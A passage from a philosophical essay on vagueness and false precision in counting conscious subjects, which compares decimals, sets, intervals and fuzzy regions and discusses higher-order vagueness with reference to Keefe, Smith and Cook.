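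Cook's reply helps someone who wants to rank or graph workspaces more than someone who wants a total. If only the order is real, then "two systems at 0.5 make one subject" is also an artefact of the model, and so is any welfare total based on it. In *Modelling vagueness* (2012), Keefe criticises theorists who defend a numerical theory by calling its unwanted features mere artefacts. Her criticism is hardest to answer when a theorist decides which features are artefacts only after seeing which ones cause trouble. A defender of decimals for subjects could avoid this by saying in advance that the order is real and the sums aren't, but would then give up most of what distinguishes a count from a ranking.

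Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, agrees with the critics that nothing could determine that "Bob is bald" is true to degree 0.61 rather than 0.6 or 0.62. He keeps degrees of truth anyway, because his theory, fuzzy plurivaluationism, doesn't require a single correct assignment of them.

Smith's approach carries over to subjects quite well. We can keep all the acceptable curves for the workspace and accept only what holds on all of them, such as the order of the systems. If the values are amounts that add up, four systems of size 1,250 contain between 0.28 and 1.29 subjects in total, depending on which of the three curves we use, so it isn't settled whether they add up to a whole subject. The approach answers the complaint that there is no exact value, because it doesn't require one. However, someone still has to specify which curves are acceptable.

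### The alternatives are exact too

Intervals and sets, which people who distrust decimals often prefer, are also exact. The open interval (0,1) still leaves a sharp line between workspaces of size 1,000 and 1,001, and the set {0,1} specifies exactly which counts are possible. A vector for Aleph's two hundred robots replaces one decimal with two hundred, each of them exact.

A claim is falsely precise when its truth depends on digits that nothing supports. "Fewer than a billion people live in Peru" contains an exact number but isn't falsely precise, since it would be just as true with 900 million. For a system of size 1,500, the record {0,1} also avoids the problem, because shifting the edges of the unclear range by 50 or 100 units wouldn't change it. For a system of size 1,003, such a shift could change the record. A decimal such as 0.47 has the problem at almost every size, because a small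 change to the curve would make it wrong.

Larger sets are more open to the charge of false precision. The set {1, …, 201} for Aleph implies that 201 is a possible count and 202 is not, which is reasonable if each machine can have at most one mind. It also implies that 187 is possible, which could easily be wrong if the robots are linked so that they can separate only a platoon at a time.

The vector involves the most claims, but some can be wrong while others are right. Suppose each of its two hundred entries has a 99 per cent chance of being correct to two decimal places, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are correct is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent, so the vector probably contains at least one error. Its sum can still be fairly reliable if some entries are too high and others too low. But if a mistaken theory makes every entry 0.05 too high, the sum is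 too high by ten.

### Where the borderline cases begin

The boundaries of a range of unclear cases are themselves unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, the borderline between day and night. We are as unsure when twilight begins as when day ends, so there seem to be borderline cases of being a borderline case, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The encyclopedia suggests that we are slow to notice it because we tend to discuss definite cases of twilight and pass over the moments just before. Examples about consciousness have the same bias. A workspace halfway between the clear cases makes {0,1} look easy to apply.

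Marra treats the question of where the unclear range starts as related to artificial precision but separate from it, and the difference matters for comparing records. The choice between 0.61 and 0.62 needs a reason at every point on the scale, while the boundary of the unclear range is in question only near its edges. Using a set therefore avoids most of the problems of using a decimal, but not all of them.

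Blurring an exact boundary does not remove the precision, because it replaces that boundary with two more. Suppose a real system has no stipulated endpoints, and we say that the unclear cases begin somewhere between sizes 950 and 1,050. Those two numbers are also exact, and blurring them requires further numbers. A single sharp line between subjects and non-subjects becomes two lines when we add an unclear range, four when we blur both edges, and 1,024 after ten rounds.

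Blurring could still be worthwhile if each new band were much narrower than the last, because being wrong about an edge by two units is less serious than being wrong by two hundred. But the bands may not get narrower, since we may know even less about where "possibly unclear" starts than about where "unclear" does.

The repetition is harmless if an exact value exists and we just don't know it. A scientist who reports 0.8 plus or minus 0.1 is describing the state of the evidence, and can stop when more detail would make no difference. But if there is no exact value, the repetition concerns the facts themselves, and stopping after two rounds leaves boundaries that don't exist in nature.

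Some philosophers try to end the series at once with the "columnar" view, which Keefe (2015) examines and rejects in *Modelling higher-order vagueness*. On this view, every borderline case is also a borderline case of being borderline, and so on without end, so there is only one unclear zone, with no clear core. But this would undermine the set {0,1} as well. If no system were ever definitely borderline, we could never say definitely that {0,1} was the right record, even for a workspace exactly in the middle.

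Regions have the same difficulty in more dimensions. A box that allows each of Aleph's robots an integration between 0.4 and 0.6 has two exact limits for each robot, or 400 in total. A fuzzy region, in which each possible vector belongs to some degree, has no hard limits but requires a number for each of the infinitely many points inside it. Those numbers are doubtful too, so the false precision remains and has probably grown.

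Smith's 2011 survey of responses to these problems includes a "fuzzy metalanguage", which means describing the degrees themselves in vague terms. The everyday version is to write "roughly a quarter" or "unclear, but probably not far from one subject". "Roughly" has no exact boundary, so it can match an inexact fact without a further series of numbers, but we can't calculate with such terms in the usual way.

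Sometimes a decision doesn't require the calculation. The vet who knew only that one patient's pain was below 10 units could treat the animal with 12 units first, even if the limit were blurred from 10 to 10.5. If the other animal's pain were 10.2 units, the blurring would matter, and writing the interval more carefully wouldn't tell the vet which animal to treat first.
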